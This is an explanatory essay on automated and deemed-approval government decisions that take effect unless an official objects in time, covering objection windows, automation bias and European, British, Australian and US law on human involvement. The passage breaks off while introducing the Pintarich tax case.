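# Automated government decisions that take effect unless an official objects in time

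## How a decision can take effect because nobody objected

In a default-to-execute procedure, a proposed action takes effect at a deadline unless someone with the power to stop it does so. An approve-first procedure instead requires an official's approval before anything takes effect. Public authorities use both. A default-to-execute procedure does not require a computer. For example, a statute can provide that a permit application counts as granted if the authority lets the deadline pass. Software lets an authority apply the same procedure to thousands of cases at a time, and to stopping a payment or cancelling a grant as readily as to issuing a permit.

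In an invented case, a café owner applies to her town for a licence to put tables on the pavement. The tables will take up 1.5 metres, and the town requires 2 metres of free pavement beside them. A program processes her uploaded plan, misreads the pavement's width as 3.8 metres instead of 2.8, and drafts a licence. The one official who handles these licences has four hundred other files and does not open hers.

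Under an approve-first procedure, the draft is still a draft after thirty days, or even ninety, if no official has approved it. The program's mistake harms nobody, because there are no tables on the pavement. But the owner has lost her summer trade, and would have lost it even if the program had measured correctly.

Now suppose the town runs a default-to-execute procedure with a thirty-day deadline. The official still does not open the file. After thirty days, the program issues the licence and emails it to the owner. She has her tables out by the weekend, leaving people with prams and wheelchairs 1.3 metres to pass each other. The program makes the same mistake as before and the official is just as busy, but under this procedure the official's inaction lets the mistake take effect.

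### The four parts of the procedure

Every default-to-execute procedure has a proposed action, an objection window, a person who may object and a rule for what happens when the window closes. Software can propose the action, start the objection window, send the alert and execute the action when the window closes. Some systems do one of these jobs and others do all four, so readers learn very little from the statement that a city "uses AI for permits".

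The proposed action can come from the authority or from the applicant, whose request serves as the proposal. Some of the permit software that authorities now use works only at the proposal stage. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, describes a pilot in Louisville, Kentucky, that flags missing information before an application reaches a reviewer, while city employees remain responsible for the final decision. An English prototype does more. According to BDC Magazine's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), it sorts householder applications (for loft conversions, extensions and the like), summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. The government plans to have a qualified officer review and approve every assessment before any decision. This is still an approve-first procedure, because the homeowner gets no permission if the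 officer does nothing.

The objection window is the time in which an official can stop a proposed action before it is carried out automatically. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly describes a "critical window" in which a human operator can still review an automated system's behaviour before its output takes effect. The time actually available for review depends on when the clock starts. *The judge and inert administration* (2023), a survey by ACA-Europe for an association of supreme administrative courts, describes a Scottish rule that lets developers of certain wind turbines begin work 28 days after the planning authority receives the application, unless the authority has given notice that the project needs formal approval. Days the application spends in the post room count towards the 28. A computer system can start the clock on a thousand cases in the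 same second without any increase in the number of people available to read them.

To object, an official needs the authority to stop the action, enough information to see what is wrong with it, and notice that the objection period has begun. Software often sends this notice by email or shows it on a dashboard. An alert emailed to an official who is on leave may still start the period. An official who opens the file may also check too little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. For example, an official who sees no warning beside the café's application may conclude that the program found the measurements acceptable. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, note that operators become more likely to trust a system the longer it has performed well, so a good record can make occasional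 mistakes harder to catch.

When the deadline passes, a decision may take effect under a legal rule without anyone doing anything more. In the Scottish example, the developer gets no confirmation and doesn't need one to start building. In a computer system, a program issues the licence or stops the payment. Designers could instead make the procedure respond to a missed deadline by, for example, sending the case to a second official or moving it to the top of the queue.

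Two figures describe how such a procedure works in practice. The unreviewed share is the proportion of actions that take effect without an official looking at them. The override rate is the proportion of the system's proposals that officials change or stop. Suppose the system in the café owner's town proposes 1,000 licences in a year, and officials open 300 of them and stop 15. The override rate is 1.5%. Officials did not read 700 of the 985 licences that took effect, so the unreviewed share is about 71%. Someone who saw only the override rate might think the system was nearly always right, but officials stopped 5% of the proposals they read.

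### What the default does, and whose silence counts

Some defaults grant something, while others take something away. Deemed approval, which lawyers also call positive silence or tacit approval, is a legal rule that treats an application as granted if the authority has not answered by the deadline. Deemed refusal is the opposite rule, under which silence counts as a refusal that the applicant can appeal. Most legal systems have both kinds of rule, according to ACA-Europe.

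Deemed refusal exists largely for the applicant's benefit, because it gives her a refusal to appeal against when the authority has not decided. Mondaq's *Deemed Refusal Appeals In NSW* explains that most development applications in New South Wales count as refused after 40 days without a decision (60 or 90 days for some larger or more complicated kinds). The applicant can then go to court, and since March 2026 she can do so at any time until the authority decides. She loses nothing through the deemed refusal, since she had no permission to build before it.

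A default can take away something people already rely on. Suppose a café owner has a valid licence for tables on the pavement, and the town's software compares licence holders with a register of insured businesses. Her insurer has misspelled her name, so the software finds no match and schedules her licence for cancellation in fourteen days unless an official objects. No official does, and the licence is cancelled. A second program then detects the tables, finds no licence and issues a fine, and a third adds the unpaid fine to her business rates. This is an example of escalation, in which harm grows over time or across stages because an unnoticed error triggers further automatic steps.

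The two kinds of default also differ in who would probably report a mistake. If the town wrongly grants the licence, the owner has no reason to complain, and the people who squeeze past her tables may not know there was a deadline or whom to write to. If the town wrongly cancels it, the owner will soon find out, but by then she will be contesting a decision that already binds her.

Some authorities let software approve applications automatically but require an official to refuse one. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa. The software issues the authorisation automatically if its checks against police, migration and other databases produce no hit. If there is a hit, the application goes to a national office, where a person decides. Norway's immigration directorate has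 used the same division for family residence and citizenship applications. Neither system gives an official a period in which to object to a grant, so neither is strictly a default-to-execute procedure.

In a default-to-execute procedure, a decision takes effect if the official does not object. Many public decisions depend instead on whether the citizen responds. For example, a benefits office asks a recipient to confirm her income by the end of the month and stops the payment if she does not reply, even though she may have moved house or be in hospital. If a caseworker has to approve every stoppage, the procedure is still approve-first for the official.

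Many systems act when both the recipient and the official fail to respond. For example, when a recipient misses the deadline to answer a letter, software proposes to stop her payment, and the payment stops unless a caseworker objects within five days. If it stops, both people have failed to act, and their reasons may be unrelated. The five days are meant to protect recipients who could not answer the letter, but they do so only if the caseworker reviews the case.

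### The place of the design on a scale of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles, distinguishes approving a computer's action from vetoing it. It sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest, a human does the whole job up to the point of handing it over to the computer. At the highest, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. At level 5, in the original wording reproduced by Tsamados and colleagues, the computer selects an action and "implements it if human approves". At level 6 it selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". A procedure in which software drafts a decision and an official must approve it belongs at level 5, and one in which the decision takes effect unless an official objects in time belongs at level 6.

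A later version of the list is now better known. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes it, crediting Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). In this version, the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The 1978 wording required sufficient time, so a system that gave its operator too little did not reach level 6, but any period qualifies under the later wording. The café owner's town meets the older standard only if thirty days is plenty of time for one official with four hundred files.

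Shneiderman objects to the scale's single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had themselves proposed separating four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it), so that designers could automate each to a different degree. This fits permit systems better than a single number. Louisville's pilot works on the information in an application and leaves the choice and its execution to staff, while the program in the café case carries out all four stages. Tsamados and colleagues add that there is no proper guidance on how to apply the scale's levels in different settings, and that its creators came to rely on it less.

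The levels also describe what a person is able to do, whether or not the person does it. At level 7, the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. If no official ever opens a file during the objection window, a level 6 system makes the same decisions as a level 7 system, only thirty days later. An approve-first system can also let the computer's decisions take effect unreviewed if officials click "approve" without reading.

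### The case for the design and the case against it

Defenders argue first that applicants wait too long when nothing can proceed until an official approves it. CBS News' *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology* describes a bar that opened six months late because of the city's permit process, and a resident who waited from March until, as she recalled, October before the city even looked at her application. Under an approve-first procedure, the applicant has to wait when the office runs late, and a default with a deadline prevents this. gov.pl's *Silent approval procedure* gives much the same reason for Poland's rule, explaining that businesses used to wait for a formal decision even in straightforward cases, which delayed investment and slowed the start of business. Officials' time is also scarce. Householder applications make up nearly 70%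 of planning applications in England, according to BDC Magazine, and an hour that a planner spends approving a loft conversion is not available for a housing estate. Defenders reason that if nearly all routine applications deserve approval, they can be approved automatically while officials look for the exceptions. The argument is weaker where software can speed up an approve-first procedure instead. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, cuts assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%, though that is the developer's own figure and a maximum.

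Critics answer that silence does not show that anyone looked at the case. An official who reads the file and agrees with it does nothing, and so does one who is ill or never saw the alert. Unless the system logs who opened the file, the record is the same in each case. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority, holds that human participation must be active and more than symbolic. A checklist from the EU supervisor, EDPS (2026), calls for more robust and "fail-safe" oversight where a system poses a high risk to people's rights, but a default-to-execute procedure tends to let the action go ahead when oversight breaks down. The objection is strongest in the debate on weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes a program whose target a human must approve from one that gives the human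 a limited time to veto. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, calls the veto arrangement unacceptable because a short time to veto would reinforce automation bias and leave no room for doubt. This objection weakens as officials get more time and fewer cases, so it applies less to a month-long window for a café-table licence than to a few seconds to veto a target. ICRAC also rejects requiring a human to approve each target, because that too produces automation bias. Clicking "approve" therefore does not prove that an official thought about the decision, though it does require someone to be present.

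## Deemed approval in law

Italy applies deemed approval to most applications. Under Article 20 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 7 agosto 1990, n. 241* (1990), the country's general act on administrative procedure, an authority's silence past its deadline counts as approval unless the case belongs to an excluded field, such as public safety or immigration. In Germany, Section 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act turns silence into approval only where another law provides for it. Article 122a of Poland's code has the same condition, according to the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the government's reasons for a bill before the lower house of parliament. When a legislature creates a new kind of permit, silence will therefore grant it in Italy unless it is excluded, but in Germany or Poland only if lawmakers provide for that.

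All three countries must also follow the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, when they require a business to get permission before offering a service. Under Article 13(4), the business is authorised if the authority does not respond in time. A country may set a different rule for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. It can therefore require an actual decision to protect people who would live next door to a business.

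### When the deadline starts and what pauses it

Suppose the café owner forgets to upload the drawing of her pavement. Under the European Union rule, the deadline does not start until she has submitted every document. The authority must tell her "as quickly as possible" that something is missing, but the directive sets no specific time limit for this. In German law, too, the period starts only once the file is complete. Under Article 42a of the *BayVwVfG* (Gesetze Bayern), Bavaria's counterpart of the federal section, the authority has three months from when it receives the complete documents, unless another law sets a different period. It can extend the period once if the case is difficult, and must give its reasons in good time.

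In Italy the deadline starts when the authority receives the application, even if a document is missing. Parliament set a default of thirty days, which decrees can lengthen to ninety, or to 180 for complex matters. If the authority doesn't respond in time, even an incomplete application can be deemed approved, unless it never reached the competent authority or was so bare that nobody could tell what the applicant wanted and why. If the town missed the deadline, the café owner's application would probably be deemed approved despite the missing drawing. Officials can pause the deadline once, for up to thirty days, to obtain information. They also pause it when they send the applicant their reasons for an intended refusal, and she then has ten days to reply.

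Starting the deadline only when the documents are complete protects officials from having to judge a file they cannot assess, but it also gives them some control over when the deadline begins. In Minnesota, section 15.99 of the state's statutes gives authorities 60 days to act on many land-use requests, with a possible 60 more, after which the request counts as approved. But according to *Permit Shot Clock*, a guide to such deadlines from the Housing Affordability Institute, an advocacy group, applicants whose projects need discretionary approval spend months or years negotiating in private before they file anything that would start the 60 days.

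Poland will soon have a rule that lets officials prevent deemed approval by asking the applicant for more information. The Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie niektórych ustaw w celu uproszczenia procedur administracyjnych* (2026), an act of 11 June 2026, extends silent approval to applications to write off small tax debts. The total can be no more than one month's minimum wage per tax and year. If the tax office has not decided within 60 days, the debt is written off. But if the office has sent the taxpayer a formal request for documents, explanations or corrections before then, the application can no longer be approved by silence. An overloaded office could avoid deemed approvals by routinely sending such requests on day 59.

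The same act suspends the tax rule when the deadline falls during a natural disaster, a state of emergency or an epidemic, and for 60 days afterwards. The Sejm evidently accepted that an office that stays silent during a flood may still have an objection. It made no similar exception for understaffed offices. The act takes effect in early 2027. Gov.pl describes silent approval as something businesses can already use, but this is true only of procedures that earlier statutes cover.

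### What an official must do to stop an approval

To prevent deemed approval in Italy, an official must communicate a refusal to the applicant before the deadline, or the authority must call a joint meeting of all the bodies concerned within thirty days of the application. A refusal that arrives late has no effect, under a clause that the Italian Parliament added to Article 2. If the deadline is thirty days, an official who drafts a refusal on day 29 but sends it on day 31 can undo the approval only through the separate and harder annulment procedure.

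New South Wales gives officials much less time. Since 21 March 2026, a council has had 14 days to decide an application to modify an existing development consent in a way that has no environmental impact, and if it does not decide in that time, the modification counts as approved. According to Mondaq, the council may ask for more information, but asking does not pause the 14 days. Mondaq advises councils to refuse the application if essential information is missing. The applicant cannot appeal against that refusal and must lodge the application again. The rule is meant to speed up approvals, but it may also lead councils to quickly refuse applications that they would have approved with one more document.

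The New South Wales rule also depends on applicants choosing the right category. A modification with even a minimal environmental impact belongs in a slower procedure without deemed approval. Council staff have to notice a wrongly labelled application within the 14 days, without help from neighbours, because the council does not have to notify anyone. According to the law firm's Mondaq article, several councils have already told the firm that applications in the fast category have risen notably.

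*PA Budget Legislation Expands SPEED Program And "Deemed Approvals" For Certain Permits* (Kantorczyk, 2026) describes how Act 45, part of Pennsylvania's budget legislation, divides the deadline into stages. For certain applications under its general permits for air pollution, the state's environmental department must point out technical deficiencies by day 20, the applicant must respond by day 25, and the department must decide by day 30. If the department uses all of its 20 days, the applicant has five days to respond and the department then has five to review the response. For renewals of four general permits for water discharges, including wet-weather sewer overflows, the corresponding deadlines are days 40, 50 and 60.

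In both cases the department needs the applicant's agreement to extend the deadline, whereas a European authority can extend it alone if it gives reasons. An applicant in Pennsylvania may still agree, because the department can refuse the permit if she doesn't. Deemed approval of a general permit is less risky than deemed approval of a tailor-made one would be, because the department wrote the general permit's standard conditions in advance, and they bind the applicant even if nobody read her application.

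### Proof that silence has taken effect

A café owner with a deemed approval has no approval document to show an inspector. European Union law partly addresses this by requiring the authority to send an acknowledgement of the application with the deadline and a statement that silence will count as approval. The owner can use it to prove that the rule applies, but not that the authority stayed silent.

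In Italy, when the deadline passes, the authority must automatically issue an electronic certificate stating that the time has run out and the application has succeeded. An office that still works on paper must email the certificate within ten days. Because an office that ignored the application might also fail to send the certificate, Parliament allowed a formal declaration by the applicant, or by the qualified professional who designed the project, to replace it once the ten days have passed. In Germany, by contrast, the applicant has to ask for written confirmation under section 42a.

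Poland will use both arrangements. A taxpayer must request a certificate that her debt is gone, and can appeal if the office refuses to issue it. For large entertainment events such as concerts, and for waste permit renewals, the Sejm requires the authority to issue a certificate promptly without a request. In both cases someone in the office has to look at the file, but only after the decision has taken effect.

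A certificate does not establish what the authority has approved, since no official has written any terms. Poland solves this for entertainment events by using the application as the terms. The organiser must state the place, the times, the maximum attendance and the number of stewards, and inspectors check the event against those details. An organiser who departs from them faces the same penalties as one who breaches an ordinary permit, up to eight years in prison. The terms are therefore enforceable, but the organiser has chosen them, and an official who read the application might have insisted on more stewards or a smaller crowd.

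### Whether the authority can take the approval back

An Italian authority can annul an unlawful approval, including one that arose from silence, but it must act within a reasonable time that cannot exceed six months. It must also show a public interest in annulment and weigh the interests of the applicant and anyone else affected. The time limit was eighteen months in 2016 and later twelve, until the Italian Parliament's *Legge 182/2025* (2025) cut it to six in December 2025. *Edilizia scatta la riforma meno burocrazia per imprese e cittadini* (2025), by the national builders' association ANCE, attributes the change to the association's own lobbying.

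The power to annul works somewhat like a second objection window, longer than the first but harder to use. It helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a neighbour discovers in the tenth month that a deemed approval was unlawful, the authority can no longer annul it on its own initiative, unless a final criminal judgment has established that the applicant obtained it by fraud. The Italian Parliament left officials an incentive to act in time, since an official who fails to do so on an application that broke the rules can still face personal liability, even though the approval stands.

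In German law, deemed approvals follow the ordinary rules on when a decision becomes final. These include sections 48 and 49 of the federal act, which cover withdrawing unlawful decisions and revoking lawful ones (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1976). Section 48 starts the time limit at a different point, giving the authority one year from when it learns of the facts that justify withdrawal. The German authority in the neighbour's case could still act in the tenth month, because its year would only just have begun. This leaves the applicant less certain that she can keep anything she has built by then.

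### Silence between authorities

Many decisions need the agreement of a second authority, which may also fail to respond. Under Article 17-bis of Italy's act, an authority that must consent to another authority's decision has thirty days to answer, or ninety if it protects the environment, landscape, cultural heritage or public health. After that, its consent counts as given. Although a citizen generally cannot obtain a heritage permit through the heritage office's silence, another authority can treat that silence as consent to its own decision. The deciding authority must still make that decision, so at least one official is involved, but that official may reasonably and wrongly assume that the specialists examined the case and found nothing wrong.

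Poland's tax rule removes even this protection in some cases. When a state tax office collects a debt owed to a municipality, it must ask the head of the municipality for consent. By law, 14 days of silence count as consent. If the tax office then lets its own 60-day deadline pass, the municipality loses the money even though neither authority decided to give it up. Lawmakers presumably accepted this risk because the amounts are small.

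US Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, governs licences to export goods that can have military uses. The Commerce Department refers applications to other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. A department that makes no recommendation within thirty days of receiving the referral and the necessary information counts as having no objection to whatever Commerce decides. Commerce must still decide, so silence alone does not give the exporter a licence. Congress replaced the underlying statute in 2018 but left existing licensing rules in force, and Commerce's regulations kept the thirty-day rule.

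### Fields in which silence cannot decide

Article 20 of Italy's act excludes silent approval in matters of cultural heritage, the environment, flood and landslide risk, defence, public safety, immigration, asylum, citizenship and health. It also excludes it wherever European law requires a formal decision. Lawmakers can later make exceptions to such a list. ANCE reports, for example, that the December 2025 reform extended silent approval to some procedures for protected buildings.

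The exclusion for European law reflects a line of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In Case C-230/00, Commission v Belgium (2001), the court considered Belgian rules that allowed environmental permits to arise from silence. It held that five directives, on waste, dangerous substances in water, groundwater, air pollution from industrial plants and the assessment of projects' environmental effects, required authorities to examine each application individually. Tacit permits were incompatible with that duty. The court had ruled the same way on groundwater ten years earlier, in Case C-360/87, Commission v Italy. On this reasoning, a tacit permit is unlawful even for a harmless factory, because the authority has not made the required assessment.

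Poland's new act comes close to this boundary. A developer who already holds an environmental decision may need the authority to confirm that its conditions are still up to date. If the authority does not respond within 90 days, the confirmation counts as given. The case differs from the Belgian one because officials did assess the project once. But the confirmation can now take effect without a check on whether anything has changed since then, such as a new housing estate beside the site.

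The draft of the Polish act met a broader version of the same objection. KRRP (2026), the national council of Poland's legal advisers, argued that a mass event, a waste installation or a water project should not be allowed to go ahead just because time has passed, since safety there depends on an authority's knowledge and judgement. It also criticised using a single technique for very different risks. The final text covers less than this criticism suggests. The Sejm limited silent approval to artistic and entertainment events, which leaves out sports matches, and to extending existing waste permits on unchanged terms. It excluded permits to collect infectious medical and veterinary waste, and did not amend the Water Law. The council's objection still applies to the events that remain, because a crowd at a concert can be as dangerous as one at a match.

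The EU has allowed some tests of AI systems to go ahead if the regulator does not respond. Article 60 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers developers who want to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both the test and the plan count as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval. Other conditions apply whether or not anyone has read the plan. Participants must generally consent, the test can last six months and be extended once for up to six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions limit the harm from a bad plan if the developer follows them, but an authority that has not read the plan may miss the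 first sign that the developer will not.

### Deemed refusal as the rival rule

New South Wales's planning act uses both deemed approval and deemed refusal. If a council does not decide in time, a minor modification is deemed approved, but an ordinary development application is deemed refused, which allows the applicant to appeal to the Land and Environment Court. The March 2026 reforms restored this right of appeal to applicants for whom it had expired, provided the council had still not decided. A Mondaq article warns councils that missed deadlines may now lead to more court cases.

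Deemed refusal means that somebody examines a project before it goes ahead, but the applicant has to pay for the appeal. A developer with a block of flats can afford one, but the café owner would spend more on a lawyer than her pavement tables earn in a summer, so a deemed refusal may leave her no better off than continued silence. New South Wales's division therefore makes some sense, because the cases that go to court are those in which a mistake could do more damage and the applicant has more reason to pay for a hearing.

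### Rezoning because a deadline expired

North Carolina's Senate Bill 1047 would approve a rezoning application, which asks to change what an owner may build on a piece of land, if the local government missed its deadline. The provision is part of a broad deregulation bill that, according to the legislative summary *Senate Bill 1047* (Evans, McGinnis and colleagues, 2026), would amend state law on energy, the environment, building codes and development approvals. The Senate passed the bill, and in early August 2026 it was still before the House. A different bill with the same title, Senate Bill 445, became law on 11 August, according to the UNC School of Government's *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026* (2026). The *Legislative Bulletin* (2026) of the NCLM, the state's league of municipalities, had described the two as "dueling" bills. The enactment of Senate Bill 445 does not by itself mean that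 the rezoning provision became law.

Overcash, in *Rezoning should require a vote, not an expired clock*, supports firm deadlines with real consequences but objects to deemed approval of rezonings. There are good reasons to treat a rezoning differently from a permit. An official who grants a permit applies existing rules, and an applicant who meets them is usually entitled to the permit, so deemed approval often gives her what she should have had anyway. Nobody is entitled to a rezoning, which changes the rules themselves for later owners of the land as well as for the applicant. North Carolina law treats it as a legislative decision that requires a public hearing. If an expired deadline could replace the vote, council members who favoured an unpopular project could also let time run out to avoid having to vote for it.

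The sponsors reply that a council that never decides has in practice refused, because the applicant keeps paying for idle land while her financing commitments lapse. Overcash reports this argument and accepts it. The Housing Affordability Institute cites a working paper by Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber which found that obtaining permits takes up 40% of total development time in Los Angeles. An outright refusal would at least let a developer redesign the project, sell the land or go to court.

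This argument shows that the council should have to decide by a fixed date, but not that an application should be approved if the council misses it. Florida instead makes local governments refund fees when they are late, and Italy lets the applicant turn to a designated senior official, who must finish the case in half the original time. Arizona lets a qualified outside reviewer take over certain late building permits, though no outside reviewer could replace an elected council's vote on zoning.

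The sponsors have a better argument in Minnesota's experience. Section 15.99 covers written requests relating to zoning, which is broad enough to include rezonings, and a failed motion to approve counts as a refusal if the members who voted against it state their reasons. A council there keeps full power to refuse, provided it meets and votes in time. That is much easier for elected members with a few rezonings on the agenda than for an official with four hundred files, so an expired deadline on a rezoning is less likely to result from overload and more likely to reflect a council's choice not to vote. This weakens the objection that a rezoning might be approved unnoticed, but strengthens the objection that council members could use the deadline to avoid responsibility for it.

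## Whether an unused power to object counts as a human decision

When an Italian authority leaves a permit application unread until the deadline expires, a statute grants the permit, and nobody claims that an official decided. It is less clear who decided when software proposed the action and an official could have stopped it. For example, a town's software schedules a café owner's licence for cancellation because her insurer misspelled her name, and an official who has fourteen days to object never opens the file. If the official decided by doing nothing, this is an ordinary administrative decision. If the software decided, data protection law in much of Europe gives the owner extra rights. A court might also hold that nobody decided, which could leave her without a decision to appeal.

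### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It protects individuals, so it covers a café owner who trades under her own name but not a company that holds the licence. Cancelling a licence clearly has legal effects, but it is harder to say whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, because the town gave an official the power to stop the cancellation.

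EU data protection regulators addressed a similar problem in guidelines they revised in 2018. As Palmiotto explains, the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. That person must have the authority and competence to influence the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Accepting the software's output as a "token gesture" is not enough. National regulators and courts have since looked at staff training, reporting lines, chains of approval and whether the person considered anything besides the output.

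By these criteria, the official who never opened the café owner's file was not meaningfully involved. He had the authority to stop the cancellation but considered none of the data. An official who clicks "approve" without reading does more than he did, and the regulators would still call that decision solely automated. This is a fairly safe inference from the guidelines, but no EU court appears to have ruled on a decision that took effect because an objection window expired.

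If the official had opened the file, checked the insurance register and chosen to let the cancellation go ahead, a person would have made the decision, although the owner would see no sign of it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the town would have to prove that the official had done this. It probably could not do so without a log of who opened which files.

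If officials open only some of the files, the decisions in those cases may be human while the rest are automated, even though all the licence holders receive the same letter. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, and the town cannot know at that point which files its officials will open. It would therefore be safest to treat every case as automated.

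In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further than the guidelines. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

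The ruling suggests that the software's proposal in the café's case could itself be the decision, even though an official formally had the last word. The argument looks stronger here than in *SCHUFA*, since the lender had to refuse the loan, while the official did not have to do anything. But the concern about a gap in protection applies less here, because a town that runs both the software and the review holds all the information and can explain the cancellation itself.

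A court would also need to know how officials use the proposals. If officials read every file and stop 5% of the cancellations, they may be relying too much on the software, or the software may be right 95% of the time. Palmiotto expects the court's test to be harder to apply outside banking. In her view, *SCHUFA* was a clear case because the evidence showed that the bank used no discretion.

Even if the software decided, the cancellation could be lawful. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes them necessary, or if EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. A statute providing for automatic cancellation after fourteen days might qualify. But the official's power to object would be a weak safeguard, because the owner cannot make the official use it. The GDPR's preamble describes a more useful safeguard for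 her, the right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

Article 22 probably covers favourable decisions too. Palmiotto relies on Veale and Binns, who point out that the EU's parallel directive on police data refers to "adverse" legal effects and the GDPR does not. On this reading, a program that issues a café licence when the deadline expires needs legal authority just as much as one that cancels it. Article 22 limits automated decisions but does not entitle anyone to a human one, so it probably does not cover deemed approval without software, where the statute grants the permit without any automated processing.

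Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

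### The British test

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took full effect. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Profiling includes scoring a person's risk of fraud, but probably not looking up the café owner's name in an insurance register.

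The better reading of the law is that a decision is solely automated if no official read the case before it took effect, though no British court appears to have decided the point. Article 22A refers to involvement in "the taking of the decision", and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says involvement must be active and more than a rubber stamp. An official who had fourteen days to stop a cancellation but was on holiday throughout could have intervened but was not involved. The ICO's test could also be read as accepting an unused power to object. Its *Meaningful human involvement* says the critical question is whether a human "can exercise real influence" before the decision is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, which arguably describes that official. Ministers could settle the point without a court, because Article 22D lets them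 specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

The answer affects the owner's rights more than the town's powers. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's view that the 2025 act turned "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British authority with a lawful basis can now let software cancel a licence on its own, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The authority must tell the owner about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. If the town could count its unused objection window as human involvement, the new articles would not require it to provide any of these safeguards.

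Police and other law-enforcement bodies have a parallel rule in section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Automated individual decision-making*, legislation.gov.uk). It uses the same test of human involvement but covers only decisions with adverse effects. Article 22A has no such limit, so it can cover an automatically issued licence.

The ICO published its updated guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March 2026. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO planned to finish the guidance in the summer and must also write a statutory code of practice, which lawyers do not expect to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). The code will carry more weight than the guidance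 because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires an authority that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

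The act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It would therefore cover software that evaluates a recipient's eligibility and proposes to stop her payment, but probably not software for café licences. A program that only follows rules written by people, such as a timer that executes every proposal after fourteen days, is not an AI system under the act.

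Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system, but it does not require anyone to examine each output. A benefits office that gave trained staff a dashboard, a stop button and five days to object would seem to comply even if they did not open a particular recipient's file. It would be less likely to comply with Article 26 if it gave one official 5,000 files, because that official would lack the necessary support. This is an interpretation, as the duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

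The drafters required more for one technology, the remote identification of people, for example from their faces. Article 14(5) forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The two-person rule suggests that the drafters knew how to require a person to approve a decision and chose not to for benefits. Under Article 60, certain tests of AI systems count as approved if the regulator doesn't respond in time. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, doubts that people can do what those policies require.

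### Whether anyone made a decision at all

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the court looked at an official's mental process to determine whether a decision had been made. A tax officer had entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter to Mr Pintarich. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest, by the end of January 2015. He paid that amount, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

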